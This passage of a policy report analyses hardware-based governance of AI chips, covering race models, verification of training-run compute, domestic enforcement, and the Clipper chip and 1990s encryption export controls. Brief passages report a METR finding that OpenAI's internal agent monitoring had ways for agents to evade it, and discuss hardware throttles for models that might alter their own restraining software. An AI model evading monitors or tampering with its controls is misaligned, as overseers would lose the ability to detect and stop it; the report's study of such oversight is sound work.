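Several of the model's assumptions fit the contest between America and China poorly:

- *One winner.* Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a continuing contest with no finish line, although the company strongly favours an American lead. If coming second is less costly, there is less reason to cut corners.
- *Fixed capabilities.* Chinese developers learn from American models and papers, so the size of the lead depends partly on what the leader publishes or fails to protect.
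- *A single choice.* The teams choose their safety levels once. Real governments can change their rules when a rival does something new.
- *A direct trade between safety and speed.* A location check hardly slows a chip, and some safety work makes a model more useful.
- *Danger only from the winner.* A model that comes second could still cause a disaster.

Roussel and colleagues also drop the assumption that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. In their model, each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear losing control of AI enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are almost level, both race. In between, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, which is the outcome critics of a one-sided rule fear.

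### If Chinese output grows faster than forecast

All these results depend on how much compute the follower has. The table uses Gan's estimates for a follower that starts six months behind. The compute shares follow from the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Leader's advantage | Advantage after a 10% overhead | Months to catch a halted leader |
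|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 58 to 1 | 52 to 1 | 12.0 |
| 7% | 14 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 9.1 |
| 18% | 5.7 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 6.0 |
| 100% | Equal | 0.9 to 1 | 4.4 |

Huawei's projected output for 2026 is nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's optimistic projection puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output, close to the middle row of the table. Chinese developers also use Western chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that even with tighter controls, America would have only about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which would put China at 9 per cent. In the first four rows, Gan assumes that the follower learns less from the leader as the follower's compute grows, so that it starts at the same pace in each row. In the last row, the follower learns nothing from the leader but starts at a higher pace because its own research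 is faster. If China gained chips and kept learning as much from the leader, it would catch up sooner than the table suggests.

#### Using a lead to pay for caution

Anthropic argues that close competition makes companies release models sooner with fewer safety checks and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. Anthropic competes with those developers and would gain from such policies, but the racing model supports its argument that close competition reduces caution.

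Location checks could add a little to the West's lead. If they stopped half of the smuggling into China, they might reduce its new compute by about a tenth. A follower that lost a tenth of its research compute would do its own research about 5 per cent more slowly and, by Gan's formula, would need an extra 0.3 months to catch a halted leader. That gain justifies a software check that barely slows Western chips. A feature that cut their performance by 10 per cent and stopped no more smuggling would probably lose the West more time than it gained.

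Faster Chinese growth weakens this defence of governance but does not refute it. If the follower has 18 per cent of the leader's compute, the leader could halt for seven and a half months, down from a year. Chip controls would still help, because by Gan's formula, slowing the follower's own research by a given percentage adds about as much time as before. Preventing the follower from copying the leader matters less, since it copies less.

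A larger lead might also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game risk far less than governments do, but the finding suggests that America could become more cautious while China becomes less so.

#### Making the rule depend on the rival

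A government could promise to relax a cap or end a pause if China trained a model above the same limit. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a verified slowdown by both America and China. A conditional rule protects the leader only if it can detect the breach and restart before the follower catches up:

detection time + restart time < catch-up time

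If both sides keep adding chips during a pause, inspectors have less and less time to detect cheating. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to notice would be in time if the follower resumed at the start, but too late if it resumed a year later.

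Governing only Western chips causes the most trouble here, because America would get no reports from Chinese chips and would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and the models China released. On-chip licences could help with the restart, since an authority could raise every developer's allowance within days, though companies would still need chips and staff ready.

If China had as much compute as America, it could catch up in 4.4 months. A conditional rule would then need very fast detection, and a false alarm could restart the race. The promise to restart may also be hard to believe. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, the leader would do better to keep waiting during the first six months, even after catching its rival cheating, because a race would be so likely to end in catastrophe.

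#### Installing features but leaving them off

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tracking AI hardware and investing in chip monitoring now, so that governments could restrain AI later if they judged it necessary. Any disadvantage from adding these features to chips is therefore separate from any disadvantage from limiting AI. Ma and Forzani's throttles leave a chip at full speed until someone triggers them, and a meter could count operations for years before any law set a limit.

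New hardware takes years to spread, so governments could not add these features in an emergency. Faster Chinese growth makes early installation more attractive, since America and its allies have the most influence over the world's chips now. But it also means the features could later achieve less on their own, because a cap on Western chips would cover less of the world's compute and would be riskier to switch on.

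A chip feature keeps its security weaknesses even while it is switched off. An attacker can look for a way to trigger a throttle from the day the chip goes on sale, but Ma and Forzani assume that no attacker can alter the hardware or reach the throttle through software. A dormant location check or meter carries little of this risk if it is not connected to the circuits that control the chip's speed. Governments worried about a race could therefore install location checks and meters early, and wait to install remote shutdown until outside experts have tried to break it.

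## Using governed chips to enforce rules on American frontier developers

American frontier developers train their models mainly on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If those chips had governance features, the US government could use them to enforce rules on almost all of the developers' work, however many Ascend chips Huawei made. The main value of governing only Western chips might therefore be domestic. That depends on what the chips would add to the powers the government already has over a handful of large companies.

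### How chips could check a reporting rule

Congress could require developers to report every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 used. But Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the US had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed such a check. It needs records on each chip, records at the developer and a register of who owns every chip.

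1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware on each chip briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.
2. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, a short code that different weights could not in practice reproduce.
3. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
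4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
6. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the run, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and compare the results.
7. If the transcript passes, they count the run's operations and check whether the developer reported it.

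The firmware has to act at random times because a developer who knew the timing could load harmless weights beforehand. Inspectors repeat only short stretches of a run because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. They also have to accept a close match, since tiny hardware differences make the results of even identical runs diverge.

Developers could keep their data and models hidden from inspectors. They would first hand over only hashes of each transcript. The checks would then run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, and inspectors would learn only the results.

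A developer might present one long training run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. Developers now often start a new round of training from a finished model, so that rule would need to change. Inspectors could instead add the operations used to train the earlier model to the new run's total.

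### How many chips inspectors would check

Inspectors need to check only enough chips to be likely to find one that took part in an undeclared run. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end, Shavit's formula simplifies to roughly:

chips to inspect a year ≈ 2.4 × operations the fleet could perform in a year ÷ operations in the run

At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the roughly 2.5 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 7.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year, so inspectors would need to check about 1,900 chips to catch a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. The table also covers the five American companies that own the most chips, which would hold about 39 million H100e at the end of 2026 if they kept their 71 per cent share of the world's stock.

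| Operations in the run | Chips checked a year, OpenAI | Chips checked a year, five largest owners | Inspectors for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 190 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,900 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 19,000 | 300,000 | 300 |

The last column uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, a small office could check for runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Checking at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would take more than the 280 active inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021 to inspect nuclear sites worldwide.

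These numbers would double if developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic. They also apply only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because weights from the first part of a large run look like those from a smaller, legal one. Spreading a run over more months would hardly help a developer, because the run would need fewer chips but inspectors would have more chances to pick each one.

### What happens when the records do not match

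A mismatch would give the regulator evidence but would not stop the chip from running. Shavit leaves the penalties to ordinary civil and criminal law. A missing chip suggests that the developer has sold or hidden it, and a damaged enclosure suggests tampering. The case is simple if the transcript is genuine but the developer never reported the run.

A transcript that fails to reproduce the stored weights is harder to judge, because the developer may have invented it, lost data or used a faulty chip. The regulator could repeat more of the run, check neighbouring chips and question staff before accusing anyone. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

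A determined developer might also fake a transcript that passes. Shavit based the scheme on an existing method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method. Regulators could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also make developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, so that nobody could later make up a history to fit the stored weights.

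That last defence works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist until training is under way. These runs are now a particular concern. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

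### What engineers have built since 2023

Nobody is known to have used Shavit's scheme on production AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has signed firmware and attestation, but Ansari's April 2026 survey still places proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, while only three included re-running declared work.

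Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone solves this, but a dishonest developer could use those chips to hide a training run.

Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs against its customers' wishes, with a mechanism that Shavit considers similar. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that removed it entirely. AI developers have more to gain from removing such limits than miners did, but more to lose if a regulator catches them.

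### What chips add to subpoenas and fines

The US government can already force a developer to act without relying on any chip feature. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A regulator could also demand a list of training runs, question engineers under oath and prosecute executives who lied. The threat of prosecution is probably enough to make most large companies report honestly.

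President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers above a compute threshold to report to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari concludes that the order showed such reporting is workable, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to deceive the government.

Chip records would mainly help show that a company's list of runs was complete. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 29,000 H100e for 100 days, just over 1 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An auditor who looked only at invoices and electricity bills could easily miss it among the company's other work. Shavit says voluntary disclosure has the same problem, because a developer can publish accurate records of some runs without proving that it did no others.

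#### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies could supply some of this evidence now. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim propose that these companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was right 95 per cent of the time in tests on ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

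The 2023 order also covered computing clusters, but only those capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A developer could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days on a cluster less than a third that size. It could also split work between several cloud companies, so the regulator would have to combine their reports.

Cloud reporting works best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their computing power. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres, so each would be reporting on itself. Chip records would be more useful for these three companies, if the regulator could trust the chips.

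### Outside assessors and company shutdown systems

Outside assessors can examine things that a chip would never record, such as whether a company properly supervises its AI agents. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring. METR designed the exercise as a pilot for giving outsiders deep access to a company's systems.

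OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. An assessor's findings can go out of date quickly, so a regulator that relied on assessors would need them to return often or stay permanently.

METR also estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from agents running on its stronger models. The range is wide partly because outsiders had to work out the total themselves. A reliable count of the work each chip had done would give them an independent total to compare with the company's logs. They would still need access to the logs to determine whether an agent had behaved badly.

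Companies can also stop their own models much faster than a regulator could. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is meant to do the same if it fails. A government could order OpenAI to stop a job using Control Room, without needing a new circuit in any chip.

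OpenAI decides when to use Control Room, and a regulator has no switch of its own, so an order to stop a job works only if the company obeys and its software still works. OpenAI describes the system as covering jobs in which models generate output, so stopping a pre-training run, which mostly reads text, might require a different method.

Ma and Forzani designed their throttles partly for cases in which a company has lost control of a model. An AI agent with broad access to a computer might be able to change the software meant to restrain it, but should not be able to reach the throttles. Ma and Forzani also simulated a cache delay that cut the speed of generating replies by 80 per cent. Combining it with the cache limit would slow both the processing of prompts and the generation of replies.

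Someone or something must still detect the danger and trigger a hardware throttle. If the signal comes from outside, a model or a person could try to block it. Control Room avoids part of this problem by stopping output when it fails, and a chip with an operating licence would similarly stop when nobody renewed the licence. But a company in control of its systems would gain little from a throttle beyond a second way to stop them.

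### The White House accord and rules before release

In late 2026 the US government relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law.

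The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to convene the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

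Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although their leaders attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both rent large amounts of computing power to AI developers, so the accord leaves out two of the companies best placed to check what developers report.

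Auditors could become the first domestic users of chip records. An auditor has to decide whether a company has disclosed all its important training runs, and random checks of chips would help. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one who asks for less. A law could set the auditor's duties, require access to the chips and make the findings available to a regulator.

Other arrangements concern finished models. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework for government access to powerful models before release. CGTN (2026) reported that the order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration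 with industry, to find and fix software flaws.

Checks before release can miss a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. A dangerous model could cause harm before its public release. A rule on training runs would apply from the start, whether or not the company released the model.

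### In-house chips, older chips and work abroad

Shavit's scheme relies on the chipmaker to write the firmware honestly. Google designs its own TPUs and trains its models on them, so it would control the main source of evidence for inspections of its own training. The same problem arises when Amazon trains its own models on its Trainium chips.

One remedy is to use a published design for the security processor. Google led development of one such design, OpenTitan, and Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt another, Caliptra. Inspectors could study the design, but would also have to check that the finished chips matched it. A domestic regulator could demand the firmware's source code and question the engineers who wrote it. A foreign government would find that much harder, so in-house chips are a smaller obstacle to domestic rules than to an international agreement.

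Older chips would remain a larger gap for some years. The five biggest American owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and an undeclared run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs only 29,000 H100e for 100 days. Some of these chips have secure hardware that might support logging after an update. Shavit suggests permanently pairing others with a host processor with the necessary security features. Measurements from outside the chip might cover the rest, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether they would work in every case.

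The owners of most AI chips are known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) to a company. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular sites, but an American regulator could require American companies to disclose the addresses of their sites.

An American developer that moved its work abroad would still be subject to American law, and its Western chips would keep recording. Chip features could help more abroad than at home, because cloud records and witnesses are harder to obtain from another country. But the host government would have to let inspectors in or let the owner send sampled chips to a neutral site.

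A developer could go further and move its headquarters, or rent chips through a foreign company that hides who is using them. Moving would be risky because the developer could lose its exemption from the November 2026 licence rule for countries such as Malaysia. Renting is more realistic for a single run. To deal with companies that pool their chips, Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners as if they were one owner, which requires far more inspections and the cooperation of other governments.

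### Who could misuse the controls

A government that could see or stop every large training run might use that power for other purposes, such as withholding a licence from a company that had criticised it or passing a developer's secrets to a rival. Existing law carries some of the same danger, and the action against Anthropic shows how quickly officials can use export controls on a domestic company. But a company can challenge an order in court and sometimes keep working until the judge decides, whereas a lapsed chip licence stops the work before the case is heard.

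Shavit's scheme limits this danger because it records training runs but cannot stop them, and because it hides the developer's data and weights from inspectors. It applies only to specialised data-centre chips. Enforcing rules on small models would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. But Shavit also argues that the public should worry about companies that own large numbers of AI chips without meaningful oversight.

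Features that can slow or stop a chip need stronger protection. Ma and Forzani would have the hardware accept an outside trigger only after verifying its signature, which identifies the sender but doesn't establish that the trigger was justified. Their throttles also slow AI work while leaving most other work on the chip largely unaffected, so mistaken or abusive use would do less damage than a complete shutdown.

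A law could divide that authority by requiring both a regulator and a court to sign any order to slow a company's chips. Licences could renew automatically unless both refused. This would make it harder for one official to punish a company, but a dangerous run might continue while the court considered the evidence. Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring only records and relying on court orders and systems such as Control Room when a run had to stop.

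## The Clipper chip and US encryption export controls of the 1990s

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt phone calls strongly but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Fear that officials would abuse this access helped defeat the plan, and several opponents of location checks on AI chips now cite Clipper as a warning. US limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s are in some ways closer to governing only Western-designed AI chips, because they restricted American companies while many foreign rivals faced looser rules.

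### How key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. Key escrow means leaving a copy of the key with someone else, in this case the government. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had designed Skipjack in secret.

Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent device key. Two escrow agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury, each held one share of that key, and neither could learn anything about the key from its share alone. To rebuild the key, investigators would compare the two shares bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For example, shares of 0110 and 1011 give the key 1101.

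The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes what would happen during a call and a wiretap:

1. The two phones agree on a new session key for the call.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its device key.
3. It adds its serial number and a checksum, a short code that depends partly on the session key. It then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips share. The result is the law-enforcement access field.
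4. The chip sends this field to the other phone, whose chip will not decrypt the call unless the checksum is right.
5. Investigators record the call and the field, then use the family key to read the serial number.
6. The escrow agencies look up that number and hand over their shares. Investigators rebuild the device key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

A dishonest official at one agency could not listen in alone. But a device's key would decrypt any recorded call from it, so once investigators had the key, the scheme relied on them to stay within their court order.

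### What Matt Blaze found in 1994

Blaze was then a researcher at AT&T. The NSA gave him a computer card whose chip had the same escrow functions as Clipper, and agreed that he could publish his results. He wanted to know how the system stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine access field.

The receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key inside the field, because it did not have the sender's device key. It relied on the checksum, which was so short that someone could use trial and error to find a false field that passed. The call would still have Skipjack's full protection, but the field would be useless to investigators.

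The New York Times (1994) reported Blaze's view that the flaw would not let a third party break a coded conversation. The flaw could, however, leave Clipper no more useful to the government than products for which the government held no keys. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design goal of secure communication that allowed lawful wiretaps, and stressed that private use was voluntary.

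Blaze had found a way for users to stop the government from reading their messages. The flaw did not give outsiders access, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The closest parallel with AI chips is therefore a smuggler who fakes a chip's reply to a location check. A ping check is harder to fool this way than Clipper's checksum, because the server can test the chip's signature directly.

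### Who bought the devices and why the scheme died

AT&T's original device, announced in 1992, had no escrow. It plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public cipher with 56-bit keys. Officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper, and the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

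According to Blaze, no other company produced a full product based on the escrow system. In 1994 the administration adopted Clipper as a standard for sensitive but unclassified government phone calls. Private customers had less reason to buy it, since a device protected a call only if the other person had one too. Criminals could avoid it by using something else.

Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw he found. The escrow agencies would have had to protect a growing database of secret keys, an attractive target for spies. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Many cryptographers did not trust Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, because they were not allowed to examine it. The NSA declassified it only in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

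The harm that police had predicted was slow to appear. In 2010, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that they could often get the unencrypted information from a computer at one end of the conversation. Encrypted messaging apps have spread widely since then, so the figures do not settle the argument about police access, but they show that a government may have other ways to get what it wanted from a chip, as American regulators do with cloud records and subpoenas.

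### The 40-bit limit on exports

American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but US law classed it as a munition, and most exports needed a State Department licence. Clipper was appealing partly because companies could freely export products that used it.

In 1992 officials agreed with the Software Publishers Association on easier export rules for mass-market software with keys of no more than 40 bits. The rules also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that computers use to agree on a secret key. Public keys have to be longer because attackers can break them by faster methods than trying every possibility. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as most likely a political compromise.

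A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for one on a single $83,000 computer, which could test about 830,000 keys a second:

2<sup>40</sup> ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

The student's search took eight days, and on average a search finds the key about halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. But by 1999, privacy campaigners had broken a 56-bit key in less than a day using a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers.

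The export limit also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but the downloadable version had only 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module worldwide. The National Research Council found that coding a second version cost companies relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. Chip companies have an even stronger reason to make only one version, because designing a separate chip is expensive. A hardware feature that a law required only for exports could therefore easily end up in American data centres too.

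### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the limits argued that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. By the end of 1997, Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 656 foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) raised the count to 805, from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. An industry coalition that opposed the controls paid for part of their work.

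The National Research Council had been more cautious about such counts in 1996. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all the products on its list but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products themselves. Even the brochures revealed serious weaknesses, such as a British product that accepted keys a single character long. The council saw no reason to think American security products were better on average. Many buyers on both sides of the Atlantic were therefore probably getting poor protection.

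Most customers, however, wanted encryption built into a browser, a word processor or an office messaging system. Few foreign companies offered that, and a government study in 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption because foreign alternatives were scarce, though it could not separate the controls' effect from that of most users' lack of interest in security. Major powers made their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect.

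Foreign companies soon began to fill the gap. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet-banking market, according to a federal advisory committee report reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the company had used it to win customers for much larger products and had begun to expand into other kinds of electronic commerce.

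### Estimating lost sales

The Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project, which all represented technology companies, tried to estimate the cost of the export controls. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated the cost to the whole economy.

| Estimate from | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
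| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Annual sales of encryption products at risk by 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Annual sales of related computer systems at risk by 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute | Losses across the US economy by 2002 | $35–96 billion |

The groups were measuring different things. A company may keep most of its at-risk revenue, and an office system worth thousands of dollars may contain only a few dollars' worth of encryption. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. As with satellites, foreign customers who expect licensing trouble may never contact US companies. Others may choose a foreign product because it is cheaper and never mention encryption.

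Forecasts of lost AI chip sales will have the same problems. A buyer who rejects an Nvidia chip may also reject the networking equipment and software that go with it, so a forecaster could reasonably count the loss as the chip alone or the whole data centre.

### How the limits ended

The National Research Council recommended in 1996 that the government gradually relax the export controls without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easy to export. It expected strong encryption to spread eventually whatever the government did, but thought the remaining controls would give intelligence agencies time to adapt.

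The administration instead used the export limits to promote a new form of escrow. *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history by the Congressional Research Service, describes the rules that officials issued in December 1996. A company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, and officials would renew its licence every six months only if it was making progress. Under key recovery, a private company or the customer's own organisation could hold the spare key, but had to give it to investigators with legal authority. Exported products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

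Administration officials acknowledged that key recovery needed global agreement, because customers who disliked it could buy encryption from a country that did not require it. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, neither endorsed nor rejected government access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations, and Canada, France, Germany and others later relaxed their own encryption rules.

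Courts disagreed about the export controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish the source code of a cipher. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the US Constitution, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. Other judges sided with the government. Officials had let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a diskette with the same code, and a court dismissed his challenge. The Supreme Court never settled the question. A maker of AI chips could hardly use Bernstein's argument to sell hardware without a required feature, since a chip is a manufactured product. But a rule against publishing software or designs might raise the issue again.

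In 1999 a House bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, but five committees produced conflicting versions and it went no further. That September the administration announced it would drop most of the limits. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, but in July officials dropped that requirement for European Union members and eight other countries.

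Foreign competition, court defeats, the lack of international support and the growth of online shopping all pushed the administration toward the reversal, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The U.S. Department of Commerce itself acknowledged in the late 1990s that a growing number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption products.

### Who compares AI chips with Clipper

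NVIDIA calls Clipper a "policy and technical failure" and cites it in its case against built-in controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also cites it in arguing against the Chip Security Act. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), linked the bill to both Clipper and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It said that Washington had wanted Clipper in all electronic devices, which is an exaggeration because the scheme was voluntary for private buyers.

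The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper for three reasons. A ping check needs only a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. The software would not be able to read the data on a chip. And companies would run the checks under a public law, while Clipper relied on a secret cipher and government-held keys. According to AI Frontiers, other supporters point out that iPhones and other consumer devices already have location functions.

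These differences are real but apply mainly to ping checks. A meter or operating licence would probably need new circuits. NVIDIA also objects to the phone comparison because a phone's owner chooses whether to use the feature. The Action Fund replies that a chip's owner would control the location software. That control would be limited, since an owner who switched the software off might be breaking the terms of sale. In this respect the Chip Security Act would go further than Clipper, which no private company had to use.

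### Where the comparison fails

#### Copying

In 1998 an American company, Network Associates, arranged for a Swiss company to rebuild its encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, from code printed in a book. US law allowed the export of the book but not the program. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip from printed instructions alone, because it also takes a leading foundry and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce enough to limit China's chip output.

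In the 1990s, the National Research Council found the export controls reasonably effective for encryption hardware but thought they were much easier to evade with software. AI chips are hardware, so a rule that covers only Western designs should stay effective for longer than the limits on encryption did. But trained models are as easy to copy as encryption programs, so a rule meant to stop their spread could fail for the same reason.

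#### Substitutes

By 1999 a foreign customer could choose from hundreds of encryption products, many as good as American ones. A buyer replacing a large order of Nvidia chips today has far fewer options, and Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. The 40-bit limit also weakened the encryption that customers were buying, whereas a location check leaves a chip's computing speed almost unchanged.

But in 1996 foreign companies still had little to offer customers who wanted encryption inside their everyday software, and the controls lasted only about four more years. A policy-maker who judged the competition only by the products then on sale would have underestimated it. Brokat succeeded by starting with customers who cared about encryption more than most. Huawei could likewise win its first foreign customers among governments that worry about American control, long before its chips can replace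 Nvidia's for everyone.

#### Access to content

Clipper was designed to let officials listen to people's conversations, whereas a ping shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. The on-site audits and company certifications in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) do not require access to a customer's data either.

A thief who stole Clipper's database of device keys could decrypt calls, but a ping system's database needs only the chips' public keys, which cannot be used to forge a reply. A list of the chips' owners and addresses would still be useful to a spy or a smuggler.

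Other forms of chip governance are closer to Clipper or more intrusive. Attestation can show which program a customer is running, even if it hides the data. An operating licence could disable a chip, which Clipper could not do to a telephone. If an authority issued licences with one master key, that key would need at least as much protection as Clipper's escrow database.

### Where the comparison holds

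#### Distrust and foreign marketing

Foreign encryption companies used the American rules as a selling point. Hoffman and colleagues found that Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised "no backdoors" and offered to prove it. Utimaco, in Germany, guaranteed that its products were free of escrow requirements. Other companies told customers that American export products were too weak to use. In January 1999 India's defence research organisation gave the same warning to another government body, which replied that it might require the country's financial institutions to buy Indian security software.

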